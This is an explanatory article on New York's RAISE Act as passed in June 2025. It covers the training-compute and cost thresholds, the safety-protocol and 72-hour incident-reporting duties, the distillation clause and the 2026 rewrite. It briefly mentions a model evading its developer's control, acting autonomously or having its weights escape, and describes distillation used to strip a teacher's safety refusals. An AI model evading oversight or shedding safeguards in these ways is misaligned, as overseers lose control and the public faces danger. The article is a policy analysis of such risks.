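# New York's RAISE Act as Passed in June 2025: Coverage, Deployment Ban and Penalties

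## What was the RAISE Act, and which version passed in June 2025?

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York law regulating developers of the artificial intelligence models that cost the most to train. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored it, both houses of the legislature passed it on June 12, 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19. The version passed in June required these developers to write and publish a safety plan and to report dangerous incidents to the state within 72 hours. It also barred them from deploying any model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or of at least $1 billion in damage. The Attorney General could seek fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for a later one.

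Hochul signed the act on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it, and she signed the rewrite in March 2026. Three texts are therefore called the RAISE Act. The *March print* is S6953, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) as Gounardes introduced it on March 27, 2025. The *June text* is S6953-B, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) as both houses passed it; its Assembly companion bill is A6453-B. The *amended act* is the 2026 rewrite. The three differ on who must comply, what developers may not do and how large the fines are, and some summaries attribute a provision of one text to another.

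Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to RAISE the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025) traces the inspiration for the act to SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI safety that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024 over concerns that it could stifle innovation.

### Training compute as a measure

The kind of AI model at issue consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the arithmetic that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the values of the weights. The developer's computers run an example through the model, measure how far the output is from the desired one, and adjust each weight slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over trillions of fragments of text.

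An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The June text gives integer operations (on whole numbers) and floating-point operations (on numbers with a fractional part) as examples. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. Engineers often estimate it at about six operations per weight for each fragment of training text, so a model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion fragments needs roughly 6 × 10^24 operations.

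A legislature that wants to regulate dangerous models can use the operation count because developers can forecast it before training and record it during training. By contrast, nobody can list a new model's abilities before the model exists, and experts disagree about how to test for them afterwards. The count tends to rise with a model's abilities. It also rises with cost, so a high threshold spares small firms. But it is only a proxy for danger, because two models with the same count can differ considerably in ability, and better methods let later developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. The June text set its main threshold at 10^26 operations combined with $100 million in computing costs.

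Explaining his vote, Gounardes told the Senate that he was not talking about chatbots, ChatGPT or Gemini, and that his target was the most expensive technology "at the highest level of computing power", according to the transcript, the New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2025). But most people use models of this kind through chatbots, and MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, expected the bill to cover OpenAI and Google along with Anthropic, xAI and Meta in its analysis *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025). A charitable reading is that Gounardes meant the bill would place no burden on people who use chatbots.

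### The June text, section by section

The bill added one article, 44-B, to the state's General Business Law. Section 1420 defines fourteen terms. A *frontier model* is a model above the two thresholds just given, or a sufficiently costly smaller model trained from such a model or its outputs. A *large developer* has trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. *Critical harm* is harm on the scale already described, caused in one of two listed ways. To *deploy* a model is to use it or make it foreseeably available to others, with exceptions for training, evaluation and legal compliance.

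The most important definition in practice is that of the *safety and security protocol*, the plan that each large developer had to write. The plan had to describe reasonable protections that, if they worked, would "appropriately reduce" the risk of critical harm, along with cybersecurity against theft or misuse of the model, including by sophisticated attackers. It had to explain in detail how the developer would test whether the model posed an unreasonable risk. The tests had to cover whether someone could misuse the model, modify it, run it on more computing power, combine it with other software or use it to build another frontier model in a way that raised the risk, and whether the model could evade the control of its developer or user. The plan also had to name senior staff responsible for compliance. The definition does not set a level of protection or require a particular test. The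 legislature used general terms such as "reasonable" and "appropriately" instead of numbers, and left the content to each developer.

Section 1421 contains the duties. Before deploying a frontier model, its large developer had to:

- implement a written safety and security protocol, and keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model stayed deployed plus five years;
- publish the protocol, with redactions to protect such things as trade secrets, privacy and public safety, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, who could ask for a version with only the redactions that federal law requires;
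- record its tests and their results, as and when reasonably possible, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the testing procedure, and keep those records for the same period;
- put appropriate safeguards in place to prevent an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

It could not deploy the model if doing so would create such a risk. Once a year, it had to review the protocol in light of its models' changing capabilities and industry practice, and publish any material revision. It had to disclose safety incidents within 72 hours. It also could not knowingly make false or materially misleading statements or omissions in or about these documents.

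The 72 hours ran from the moment the developer learned of an incident, or learned enough to form a reasonable belief that one had occurred. The report went to the same two offices and needed only the date, the reasons the event qualified and a short, plain description. Any known case of critical harm was an incident. Four lesser kinds of event counted only if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm": a model acting on its own other than at a user's request; the theft, leak or escape of its weights; a critical failure of technical or administrative controls; and unauthorized use. Suppose an employee stole a model's weights by copying them onto a private drive, but nobody was hurt and the employee's intentions were unknown. The developer would still have to decide whether the theft amounted to demonstrable evidence, and it could argue either way while the 72 hours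 ran.

The amended act treats that example differently. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that Hochul signed as S8828, keeps the 72-hour reporting deadline but sends the reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Unauthorized access to weights now counts as an incident in its own right only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer must also alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. A "frontier AI framework" covering ten listed topics replaces the protocol. Large developers must "comply with" this framework as well as implement it, which is firmer than the June text's requirement only to "implement" the protocol. They no longer have to keep records that allow their tests to be repeated, but must publish summaries of their risk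 assessments with each new model.

Section 1422 of the June text let the Attorney General sue for fines and court orders but gave private citizens no right to sue under the act. Section 1423 added the act's duties to a developer's obligations under other laws without relieving it of any. Section 1424 limited the act to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Section 1425, a severability clause, kept the rest of the act in force if a court struck down one part. A final clause, outside the article, set the act to take effect on the ninetieth day after the bill became law.

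### Provisions dropped between March and June

The Senate reprinted the bill twice before the vote, as S6953-A on June 3 and as S6953-B on June 9, according to Open States' *S 6953* (2025). The June text omits three obligations that were in the March print.

One removed provision would have required a large developer to hire an independent auditor each year, give the auditor access to its unredacted files, publish a redacted copy of the audit report and give the Attorney General the full version on request. MultiState attributes the removal to concerns about cost and effectiveness, and notes that California's working group on frontier AI recommended third-party audits in its final report that same week. Without auditors, the state would have depended heavily on what developers wrote about themselves. The standard for protocols also became much vaguer. In the March print, a protocol had to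 be specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it, while in the June text it need only "enable the large developer or third party to comply" with the act.

The whistleblower section was also removed. It would have barred large developers and their contractors from silencing or punishing employees who reported an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm, even where the employer was breaking no law. To explain the removal, Bores said, as quoted by MultiState, that New York's Labor Law already covered "most (if not all)" of this conduct. That may be right for ordinary staff, but the March print defined "employee" to include corporate officers and unpaid advisors who work on critical risks, so the Labor Law may not have covered everyone the section did.

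Finally, the June text dropped a duty on newcomers. Under the March print, a company about to train a model that would make it a large developer had to adopt and publish a protocol, without the testing parts, before training began. Under the June text, a company became a large developer only once it *had trained* a frontier model, so it had no duty under the act during its first such training run. This fits poorly with Gounardes's statement on the Senate floor that companies would have to develop safety plans "for the creation of their models".

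Besides making cuts, the June text added tests for a model evading control and a role for the homeland security division.

Accounts from the time of the vote do not always describe accurately what passed. Crouse (2025), in *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*, wrote that companies would have to inform consumers of security incidents, but the act directed those reports to two state offices. In a floor speech, the sponsor, Gounardes, included a "pull-the-plug contingency plan" in what the act would achieve, but no provision of the June text requires a developer to be able to shut a model down.

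### Signature and rewrite

The Senate passed the bill 58–1, with Senator Jeremy Cooney casting the only vote against, and the Assembly passed it 119–22. By custom, New York's legislature sends the governor a bill when the governor asks for it, and Hochul did not receive this one until December 9, about six months after it passed.

New York governors also have an unusual bargaining tool, the chapter amendment. The governor agrees to sign a bill as it stands, and in return the legislature agrees to pass a second bill with the changes the governor wants. No law requires the legislature to pass the second bill, but MultiState knows of no case in which it has reneged. MultiState also reports that Hochul has obtained such changes to roughly one in seven of the bills that reached her.

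According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless she could replace its whole text with that of SB 53, a transparency law for frontier AI developers that California had enacted in September 2025. She and Bores agreed on a compromise that took most of its wording from SB 53 but kept some New York features, including the 72-hour deadline, where California allows 15 days. The resulting amendment, S8828, repeals article 44-B and replaces it with a new article under the same number, which has no deployment ban and sets fines a tenth the size.

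Hochul signed the June text on December 19. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* warned at the time that it did not yet include the agreed revisions. Gounardes's announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), cites S6953B but describes the new office and the $3 million fines of the amended act, so a summary that cites a print number does not necessarily describe that print.

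### Whether the June text was ever in force

The version passed in June 2025 was probably in effect for eight days, from March 19 to March 27, 2026. The law firm Alston & Bird gave March 19, the ninetieth day after December 19, 2025, as the act's effective date, though elsewhere it gave January 1, 2027, which is the date in the chapter amendment. The amendment passed the Assembly on March 11 but didn't reach the governor until March 20, and she signed it on March 27, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

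The effective-date clauses are in A9449, the Assembly version of the amendment, titled the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Section 3 replaces the ninetieth-day rule with January 1, 2027. Section 5 makes that change effective immediately and does not backdate it. On the plain wording, then, the June text took effect on March 19 and stayed in force until March 27, when Hochul signed the amendment and postponed the effective date to 2027.

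This is an inference from the clauses and the calendar, and practitioners seem to have paid the gap little attention. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes enforcement simply as delayed until January 2027. The drafters may not have intended the gap. Section 5 starts the replacement article on the same date as the original law "takes effect", which is natural wording for a law that has not yet begun. The amendment also leaves open whether the Attorney General could sue over a violation committed during those eight days. The amended act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, under the dates Hochul signed into law.

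## How much computing did a model need before the act covered it?

The June text covered a model if its developer had both trained it with more than 10^26 operations and incurred a compute cost, as the bill defines it, above $100 million. It also covered a model that its developer had distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million.

The number 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. By the six-operations rule of thumb, training a model with a trillion weights on 17 trillion fragments of text would take just over 10^26 operations, about 17 times as many as the earlier example.

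The bill misprints the computing threshold. Both the March print and the New York State Senate's June text have "10º26", with the raised "o" that Spanish uses in ordinal numbers. Presumably the "º" stands in for a caret or a lost superscript. A court would very likely read the figure as 10^26, because the alternatives make no sense. If the threshold were 1,026 operations, every AI model in existence would exceed it, and only the $100 million test would limit which models the act covered.

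### What the compute cost included

The June text defines compute cost as the cost of the computing used in a model's final training run, based on the average published US cloud price when training began, "as reasonably assessed by the person doing the training". Almost every part of that definition could determine whether the act covered a given model.

Many large developers own their chips or rent them at a private discount. The definition instead counts what the same computing would have cost at published rates, which puts owners and renters on the same footing. The March print referred only to "average market prices". Large customers usually negotiate rates below the published ones, so the later addition of "published" probably raised the calculated cost a little and brought slightly more models into the act. It also gave the Attorney General something to check the developer's figure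 against.

The bill did not say which prices to average. Cloud companies charge different prices for the same chip, give discounts for long commitments and rent out many kinds of chip. A developer that trained a model on its own chip, which no cloud company rented out, would have no published price to use. The bill left these choices to the developer and required only that it assess the cost "reasonably". It did fix the date of the prices as the start of training, so a later fall in prices could not take a model out of the act.

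The Attorney General would not have routinely seen the calculation. The March print would have required an annual audit, along with a filing in which the developer gave the Attorney General its updated total compute cost, but the legislature removed both.

Counting only the final training run was also new in June. The New York State Senate's March print counted the computing "used in training a model", without singling out a run. Developers usually train many smaller models to choose a design before a full-scale run, and they sometimes abandon a large run that goes wrong. The June text does not count the computing used for either. Suppose a developer spent $30 million on a run it abandoned because of a fault, then $90 million on the run that produced the model. The Attorney General could have argued for a compute cost of $120 million under the March print, but under the June text the cost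 is $90 million and the act does not apply.

It is hard to tell how much spending the limit excluded. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, assumed that 40% of the computing used for AI in 2025 went to training models for release and 60% to everything else. That 60% includes research experiments but also running finished models for customers, which no version of the bill would have counted. There was a practical reason for the limit, though it may not have been what motivated the legislature. One experiment can inform several models, and a developer would struggle to say which one it belonged to.

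Developers now train most leading models in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as writing code, and training makes it more likely to repeat what succeeded. The June text leaves unclear whether the "final training run" includes both stages.

Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, and that 10^26 operations cost $140 million. The model meets the operations test with a total of 1.2 × 10^26, since that test isn't limited to the final run. The compute cost depends on what "final run" means. It is $168 million if the term covers every stage that produced the released weights, $112 million if it covers only pretraining, and $56 million if it covers only the last stage, in which case the act does not cover the model. The first reading is the most sensible, because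 "final" most naturally contrasts with trial runs, and it would be strange if a developer could take a model out of the act by training it further. Still, a developer with a model near the cost threshold could have argued for a narrower reading.

**Later fine-tuning.** A similar problem arises when a developer releases a model and then trains it further. The June text doesn't specify whether the updated version inherits the original's operations and cost or starts its own count near zero. The second reading would let a developer replace a frontier model with a better version that didn't count as one. Researchers who count models face the same choice. The research group Epoch AI treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, but it notes in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) that some policy frameworks may count each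 deployed variant separately.

### When a model passed one test and failed the other

The drafters seem to have meant the two thresholds to coincide. Whether the thresholds did coincide depended on the chip, how efficiently the developer used it, and the price of computing.

When the bill passed, many developers were training large models on Nvidia's H100 chip, which has a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, where each number takes up 16 binary digits. No training run reaches that speed, because chips sit idle part of the time until data arrives. At 40% of the top speed, an H100 performs about 396 trillion operations a second, so a training run of just over 10^26 operations takes roughly 70 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million, and the model meets both the operations test and the cost test. Below about $1.43 per chip-hour,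 the run costs less than $100 million, and the model meets only the operations test.

The 40% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. Epoch AI used a range of 20–60%, based on its historical data. The result also depends on the arithmetic format, because an H100 works about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, and the June text counts operations in both formats the same. The table gives the price at which 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million. It includes Nvidia's B200, a later chip in use in 2026, with a top speed of about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second and twice that in 8-bit.

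| Chip and arithmetic | Share of top speed | Chip-hours for 10^26 operations | Hourly price at which they cost $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 20% | 140 million | $0.71 |
| H100, 16-bit | 40% | 70 million | $1.43 |
| H100, 16-bit | 60% | 47 million | $2.14 |
| H100, 8-bit | 40% | 35 million | $2.85 |
| B200, 16-bit | 40% | 31 million | $3.24 |
| B200, 8-bit | 40% | 15 million | $6.48 |

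At $2 an hour for an H100, a developer that ran the chip at 40% of its top speed in 16-bit arithmetic would exceed the cost threshold. A developer that reached 60%, or switched to 8-bit arithmetic, would stay under it for the same number of operations. The cost test therefore favored efficient developers, although efficiency does not make a model less dangerous.

Suppose a developer starts a training run in 2026 on B200 chips, and the average published price is $4 an hour. In 16-bit arithmetic, 10^26 operations would cost about $123 million, which is above the act's $100 million threshold, so the act would cover the model. At $3 an hour they would cost $93 million, and the developer could use up to about 1.08 × 10^26 operations before the act applied. In 8-bit arithmetic at $4 an hour, the developer could use up to 1.62 × 10^26. The act therefore wouldn't cover a model trained that way with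 1.5 × 10^26 operations, even though that is 50% more than the operations test requires.

All of these cases depend on whether a dollar buys more or less than 10^18 operations, which is 10^26 operations divided by $100 million. If it buys less, any model over the operations threshold is also over the cost threshold, so the cost test excludes none. If it buys more, the cost test is stricter, and the number of operations needed to meet it rises as computing gets cheaper.

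An H100 at $2 an hour and 40% of its top speed delivers about 7 × 10^17 operations per dollar, so in mid-2025 the cost test was probably redundant for a typical run, but it would not have stayed that way. Epoch AI projected that the performance per dollar of training hardware would grow about 1.3-fold a year. If cloud prices followed, a dollar would buy 10^18 operations by about the end of 2026, and $100 million would buy about 2.6 × 10^26 by mid-2030. The change could come faster for developers who move to 8-bit arithmetic. In a comment on the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov puts the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips at 4.4 times their 16-bit speed, compared with two times for older chips. The June text had no mechanism for adjusting either threshold.

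### How many models were over the operations threshold

Very few models seemed to qualify when the legislature voted. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning estimated that two publicly available models exceeded 10^26 operations and about 30 exceeded 10^25. The first model above 10^26 in Epoch AI's data was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025. These figures are mostly outsiders' estimates, because leading developers rarely publish their operation counts. MultiState expected the bill to cover six companies, but on the public estimates most of the six had not yet released a model that large, though some may have had one in development or one that outsiders had underestimated.

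Both groups expected the number to grow quickly. Kumar and Manning first projected that the total computing used by AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. This rate was a weighted average of a historical rate of 6.3-fold and another researcher's forecast of 3.4-fold, with the forecast given three times the weight. They assigned 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that. Data from 2017 to 2023 suggested that about nine-tenths of training computing goes to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest. They assumed that this pattern would continue and that the largest model would use between 5% and 50% of the year's training computing. They then drew models at random in each size range until they had used up that range's share of the computing, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times.

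Epoch AI started with the largest training run of each year, which it projected from investment, chip performance per dollar and the length of the run, initially about 100 days. It also projected how many notable models developers would publish, and assumed that their training compute would be distributed below that of the largest model as it was from 2010 to 2024. The table gives the cumulative number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations in the two forecasts.

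| By the end of | Kumar and Manning, median (90% interval) | Epoch AI, median |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 24 (12–38) | about 30 |
| 2027 | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
| 2028 | 81 (45–148) | – |
| 2029 | – | over 200 |

The forecasts agree fairly well for 2025 and 2026, but they are not independent, since both use Epoch AI's database of notable models. Kumar and Manning report that their 90% intervals contain every count observed from 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test because they fitted the simulation to data that included those years. Epoch AI's forecast for the start of 2027 ranged from about 10 models if investment stalled to about 80 if it boomed.

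Both forecasts leave out the June text's cost test, which would have excluded some models as prices fell, and both include models that nobody develops or uses in New York, so neither is a count of the models that text would have covered. They still suggest that a fixed threshold chosen to catch a handful of models would soon have caught dozens. Epoch AI projects that 10^26 operations will be about average for a notable model by 2030.

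Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that moves with the industry, counting each year's new models within a factor of ten of the largest one to date. Their median estimate stays between 14 and 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. A legislature worried about its regulators' workload might prefer a threshold like this. The right rule depends on whether danger comes from a model's absolute abilities or from its lead over other models. The June text suggests the former, since it defines critical harm by fixed numbers of deaths and dollars.

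### Frontier models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed figures that cast doubt on both the outside estimates and the threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the same that day in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He credited rapid algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

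Epoch AI cites estimates of algorithmic progress, the improvement in training methods, that range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. At those rates, an ability that took 10^26 operations to train in June 2025 would take between 1.9 × 10^25 and 5.6 × 10^25 a year later. After two years, the low end would be under 4 × 10^24. With estimates this far apart, nobody could have known in 2025 how long the threshold would continue to cover the most capable models. But even at the slowest rate, developers could soon match a model just over the threshold with one well under it.

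The June text would not have covered most of these Claude models under its main test, though a model that Anthropic had distilled from a larger one could have qualified separately. The ambiguity about reinforcement learning would not have changed this if backslashN, a user in the LessWrong thread, is right that McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes training after pretraining. Anthropic may still have used more computing to train its largest models. Nesov guesses that Claude Mythos and Fable exceed 10^26 operations, and probably Opus 5.5 too, while several earlier Opus models fall below. He had earlier guessed about 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 models, but lowered that estimate after the disclosure. Errors of that size matter for the forecasts above, because a database of outside estimates that run too high will show too many models above the threshold.

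According to IT之家, McCandlish said that relying only on a threshold of 10^26 operations could miss capable models, and that it had already excluded an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, from the rules. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for models from large developers. He expected that change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Outsiders can't check this because the other companies keep their figures secret. But the recommendation goes against Anthropic's immediate interest, which makes the underlying disclosure easier to believe.

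A lower threshold would mean more models to supervise. Kumar and Manning's median estimate for the end of 2026 is 77 models above 10^25 operations, about three times as many as above 10^26. But lowering only the operations threshold in the June text would have had little effect, because of the cost test. On H100 chips at $2 an hour and 40% of top speed, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million. A developer would need some 7 × 10^25 operations to reach $100 million, so most of the newly eligible models would still have been excluded. As methods improve, a threshold has to fall to keep covering models with the same abilities, but the cost test raised the effective threshold.

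### Is training compute a reasonable measure of danger?

The Claude figures support an old objection to compute thresholds, that a regulator can learn too little about what a model can do from the amount of arithmetic used to make it. Some of the evidence comes from Kaplan's article, which compares models by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after pretraining. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores 137, below o1 and o3. Kaplan attributes gains in capability without lower loss to reinforcement learning.

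This comparison is limited because Anthropic did not test all the models in the same configuration and because loss does not measure the number of operations. Reinforcement learning also uses operations, so a full count for o3 would be higher than for GPT-4o even if the loss hardly changed. The figures are therefore stronger evidence against a threshold that covers pretraining alone, which is one possible reading of the June text's "final training run", than against one that includes every stage.

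Another version of the objection, unrelated to efficiency, is that an operation count doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. A fairly small model trained on biological data might help someone build a weapon, while a huge model for generating video might not.

Defenders of thresholds mostly concede this and argue for a more modest use of them. Kumar and Manning cite Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who argue that compute works as an initial filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look, which then determines what, if anything, the developer must do. On this view, compute only needs to correlate roughly with capability, as long as developers can calculate it in advance.

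The June text partly fits this defense. Passing the threshold only triggered the large developer's planning and testing duties, while the ban on deployment depended on the risk itself. A developer whose harmless model passed the threshold would therefore lose some time and money but could still release it.

The June text did not allow any state official to extend the act to a dangerous model below the thresholds, or to change the thresholds themselves. New York's legislature would have had to pass another bill. Kumar and Manning point out that the European Union's AI Office can move the 10^25 threshold in the EU's AI Act in either direction. In the month of the vote, this may have looked like a small defect in the New York bill, because the largest models were apparently also the most capable. The Claude disclosure shows that this could change within eighteen months, which seems to be the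 strongest argument against how the June text used its threshold.

Other states have started to consider broader rules. In November 2026, California published recommendations that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, along with independent testing during training and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Such standards could cover a developer however much computing its models used, but they would also apply to many firms whose models pose no serious danger. New York's sponsors chose a high threshold to avoid burdening such firms.

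### The definition in the amended act

The 2026 rewrite removed the $100 million cost test and kept the computing threshold. Under the amended act, a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that learns from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The heaviest duties apply only to developers whose annual revenue also exceeds $500 million.

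Chip prices no longer affect whether a model is covered. The model in the example above, which used 1.5 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic at a cost of $93 million, is a frontier model under the amended act if it is general-purpose. The amended act also makes clear that the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Specialized models are now excluded however many operations their developers used, an exception the June text did not have. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 remain below the threshold, since Anthropic's figure for them already includes reinforcement learning.

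## When did a distilled model count as a frontier model?

The June text also covered some much cheaper models. A small model counted as a frontier model if it was trained to imitate one that passed the main test and its own compute cost exceeded $5 million. The clause allowed distillation but put these models under the same rules as the models they imitated, so a large developer needed a safety plan, test records and safeguards before deploying one.

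Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, said in *The RAISE Act*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the clause was "largely in response to DeepSeek", a Chinese company that had released a model competitive with American ones at a fraction of the cost. He wanted the act to cover both the leading companies and those that followed them cheaply, especially from overseas.

### How distillation works

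In distillation, a developer sends a large number of prompts to a capable model, the teacher, and saves its answers. The developer then trains a second model, the student, on those prompts and answers until it responds much as the teacher does. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described current practice as using one model's outputs as training data for another.

A developer with full access to the teacher can copy more than its text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text and then picks one. Suppose a teacher gives "aspirin" 70%, "ibuprofen" 25% and everything else 5%. The student can learn all of these percentages at once if training minimizes

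−Σ p(x) log q(x),

where p(x) is the teacher's probability for fragment x, q(x) is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible fragments. The total is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. An outsider who sees only the text learns that the teacher chose "aspirin" this time, and needs many more examples to work out the rest.

The student is cheap to train partly because the teacher's developer has already paid to find successful answers. In reinforcement learning, a model may fail a hard task a thousand times before it succeeds, and its developer pays for every attempt. The student can train on the successful attempt alone. It also has fewer weights, so each fragment takes fewer operations. The trillion-weight model from the earlier example needs just over 10^26 operations to train. If it is the teacher, a student with 50 billion weights, trained on a trillion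 fragments of its output, needs 3 × 10^23, about 340 times fewer. That training costs about $420,000 on H100 chips at $2 an hour and 40% of top speed.

The student learns only what its training data contain, so a developer can leave out the teacher's refusals to help with weapons, for example, and produce a student with much of the teacher's knowledge but few of its safeguards. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, warned in an April 2026 memo that foreign companies could remove security protocols this way, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). This risk is probably the best argument for regulating a student separately from its teacher.

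### What the definition required

The New York State Senate's June text defines knowledge distillation as "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". Combined with the definition of a frontier model, this made a student a frontier model only if:

- its developer used a supervised learning technique;
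- it was smaller than its teacher;
- its capabilities were similar or equivalent to the teacher's;
- the teacher exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost;
- the student's own compute cost exceeded $5 million.

In supervised learning, every training example comes with a target answer, and training moves the model's output toward it. Training a student model on a teacher's answers plainly fits. But a developer can also have the teacher score the student's attempts at a task, then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The student gets a score instead of a target, so a developer that used only this method could have argued that the clause did not apply. Few developers would rely on it alone, because a student usually has to imitate good answers before it can produce any worth scoring, and the imitation stage would count as supervised. In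 a hybrid method, the student writes an answer and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each fragment as targets. That is probably supervised learning, even though the student wrote the text.

The bill did not define how to measure size. The number of weights is the natural choice, but many models use only some of their weights for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion at a time, so it is unclear whether it is larger than a model that uses all of its 100 billion weights. The clause did not cover a student at least as large as its teacher, however closely it copied the teacher.

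The bill also has no test for "similar or equivalent capabilities". Bores told Labenz that the student's performance had to be as broad as the teacher's, which would exclude a student that matched its teacher only at coding. The Kratsios memo shows how hard the comparison could be. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios wrote that distilled models appear to match American capabilities, but the Washington Examiner reports that he said they do not replicate the full capabilities. Both could be true of a model that does well on popular tests and worse elsewhere. Comparing the abilities that bear on critical harm, such as knowledge of pathogens, would fit the act's purpose, but the text does not limit the comparison to those.

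### Which teachers counted

The teacher model itself had to pass the main test for a frontier model. Morgan Lewis's summary omits this condition, which makes the clause look much broader than it was. Under that summary, a $6 million model distilled from any larger model with similar capabilities would have counted.

Because of this condition, the clause did not cover a student of a student. Say a lab distills its flagship into a $20 million model, then distills that one into a $6 million model. The $20 million model is a frontier model if it meets the other conditions. The $6 million model is not, because its teacher qualified only through the distillation clause. The drafters may have wanted to keep the definition from covering every later generation of distilled models, but they left a loophole. A developer could keep its final model outside the act by distilling through an intermediate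 model, though the result would probably be worse. The developer would have to keep the flagship's answers out of the last training set, or the Attorney General could argue that the flagship was a teacher too.

The clause also did not cover a model distilled from one trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, however capable the distilled model was. Bores told Labenz that the act would not have covered DeepSeek-V3, the company's best-known model at the time, because DeepSeek had trained it on the outputs of OpenAI's o1, which fell short of 10^26 operations. He said he meant the clause for a future equivalent. According to Anthropic in December 2026, most of the Claude models it released that year also fell short of 10^26 operations, so the clause would not have covered models distilled from them either.

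Bores could only estimate o1's operation count, because OpenAI has not published it. Most outsiders who distill a model likewise know what they spent on the student but not how many operations were used to train the teacher or what those operations cost. The June text did not require the teacher's developer to tell them. The definition does not depend on what the student's developer knows, so a company could have trained a frontier model without realizing it. The operation count is easier to estimate for teachers with published weights, since their developers often disclose the number of weights and the amount of training text.

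### The $5 million floor

The distilled model's compute cost followed the same rules as any other model's, including the rule that only the final training run counted. At $2 an hour for an H100 running at 40% of its top speed, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, or about 1/28 of the main threshold.

DeepSeek's technical report put the cost of DeepSeek-V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed price of $2 an hour. This excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure is slightly above the $5 million floor, but the same run would have fallen below the floor if published US prices had been under $1.79 an hour. The similarity between the two figures suggests that the report may have inspired the floor, though Bores linked only the clause to DeepSeek, not the number.

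The floor probably did not count the cost of running the teacher, which is one of the main costs of distillation. A model needs about two operations per weight to generate a fragment of text. To produce a trillion fragments, the trillion-weight teacher in the earlier example would use about 2 × 10^24 operations, which would cost $2.8 million at the same rate, compared with $420,000 for training the student. The teacher's computing is not naturally part of the student's "final training run" if the developer generates the text before training begins, but it arguably is if the teacher supplies its probabilities while the student trains. An outsider's fees for access to the teacher would not count, because they are not a cost of computing for the student's training run.

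The New York State Senate's March print counted every model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model, even if the distillation cost only $50. The $5 million figure was part of the definition of a large developer, a company that had trained at least one frontier model costing more than $5 million and had spent over $100 million on frontier models in total.

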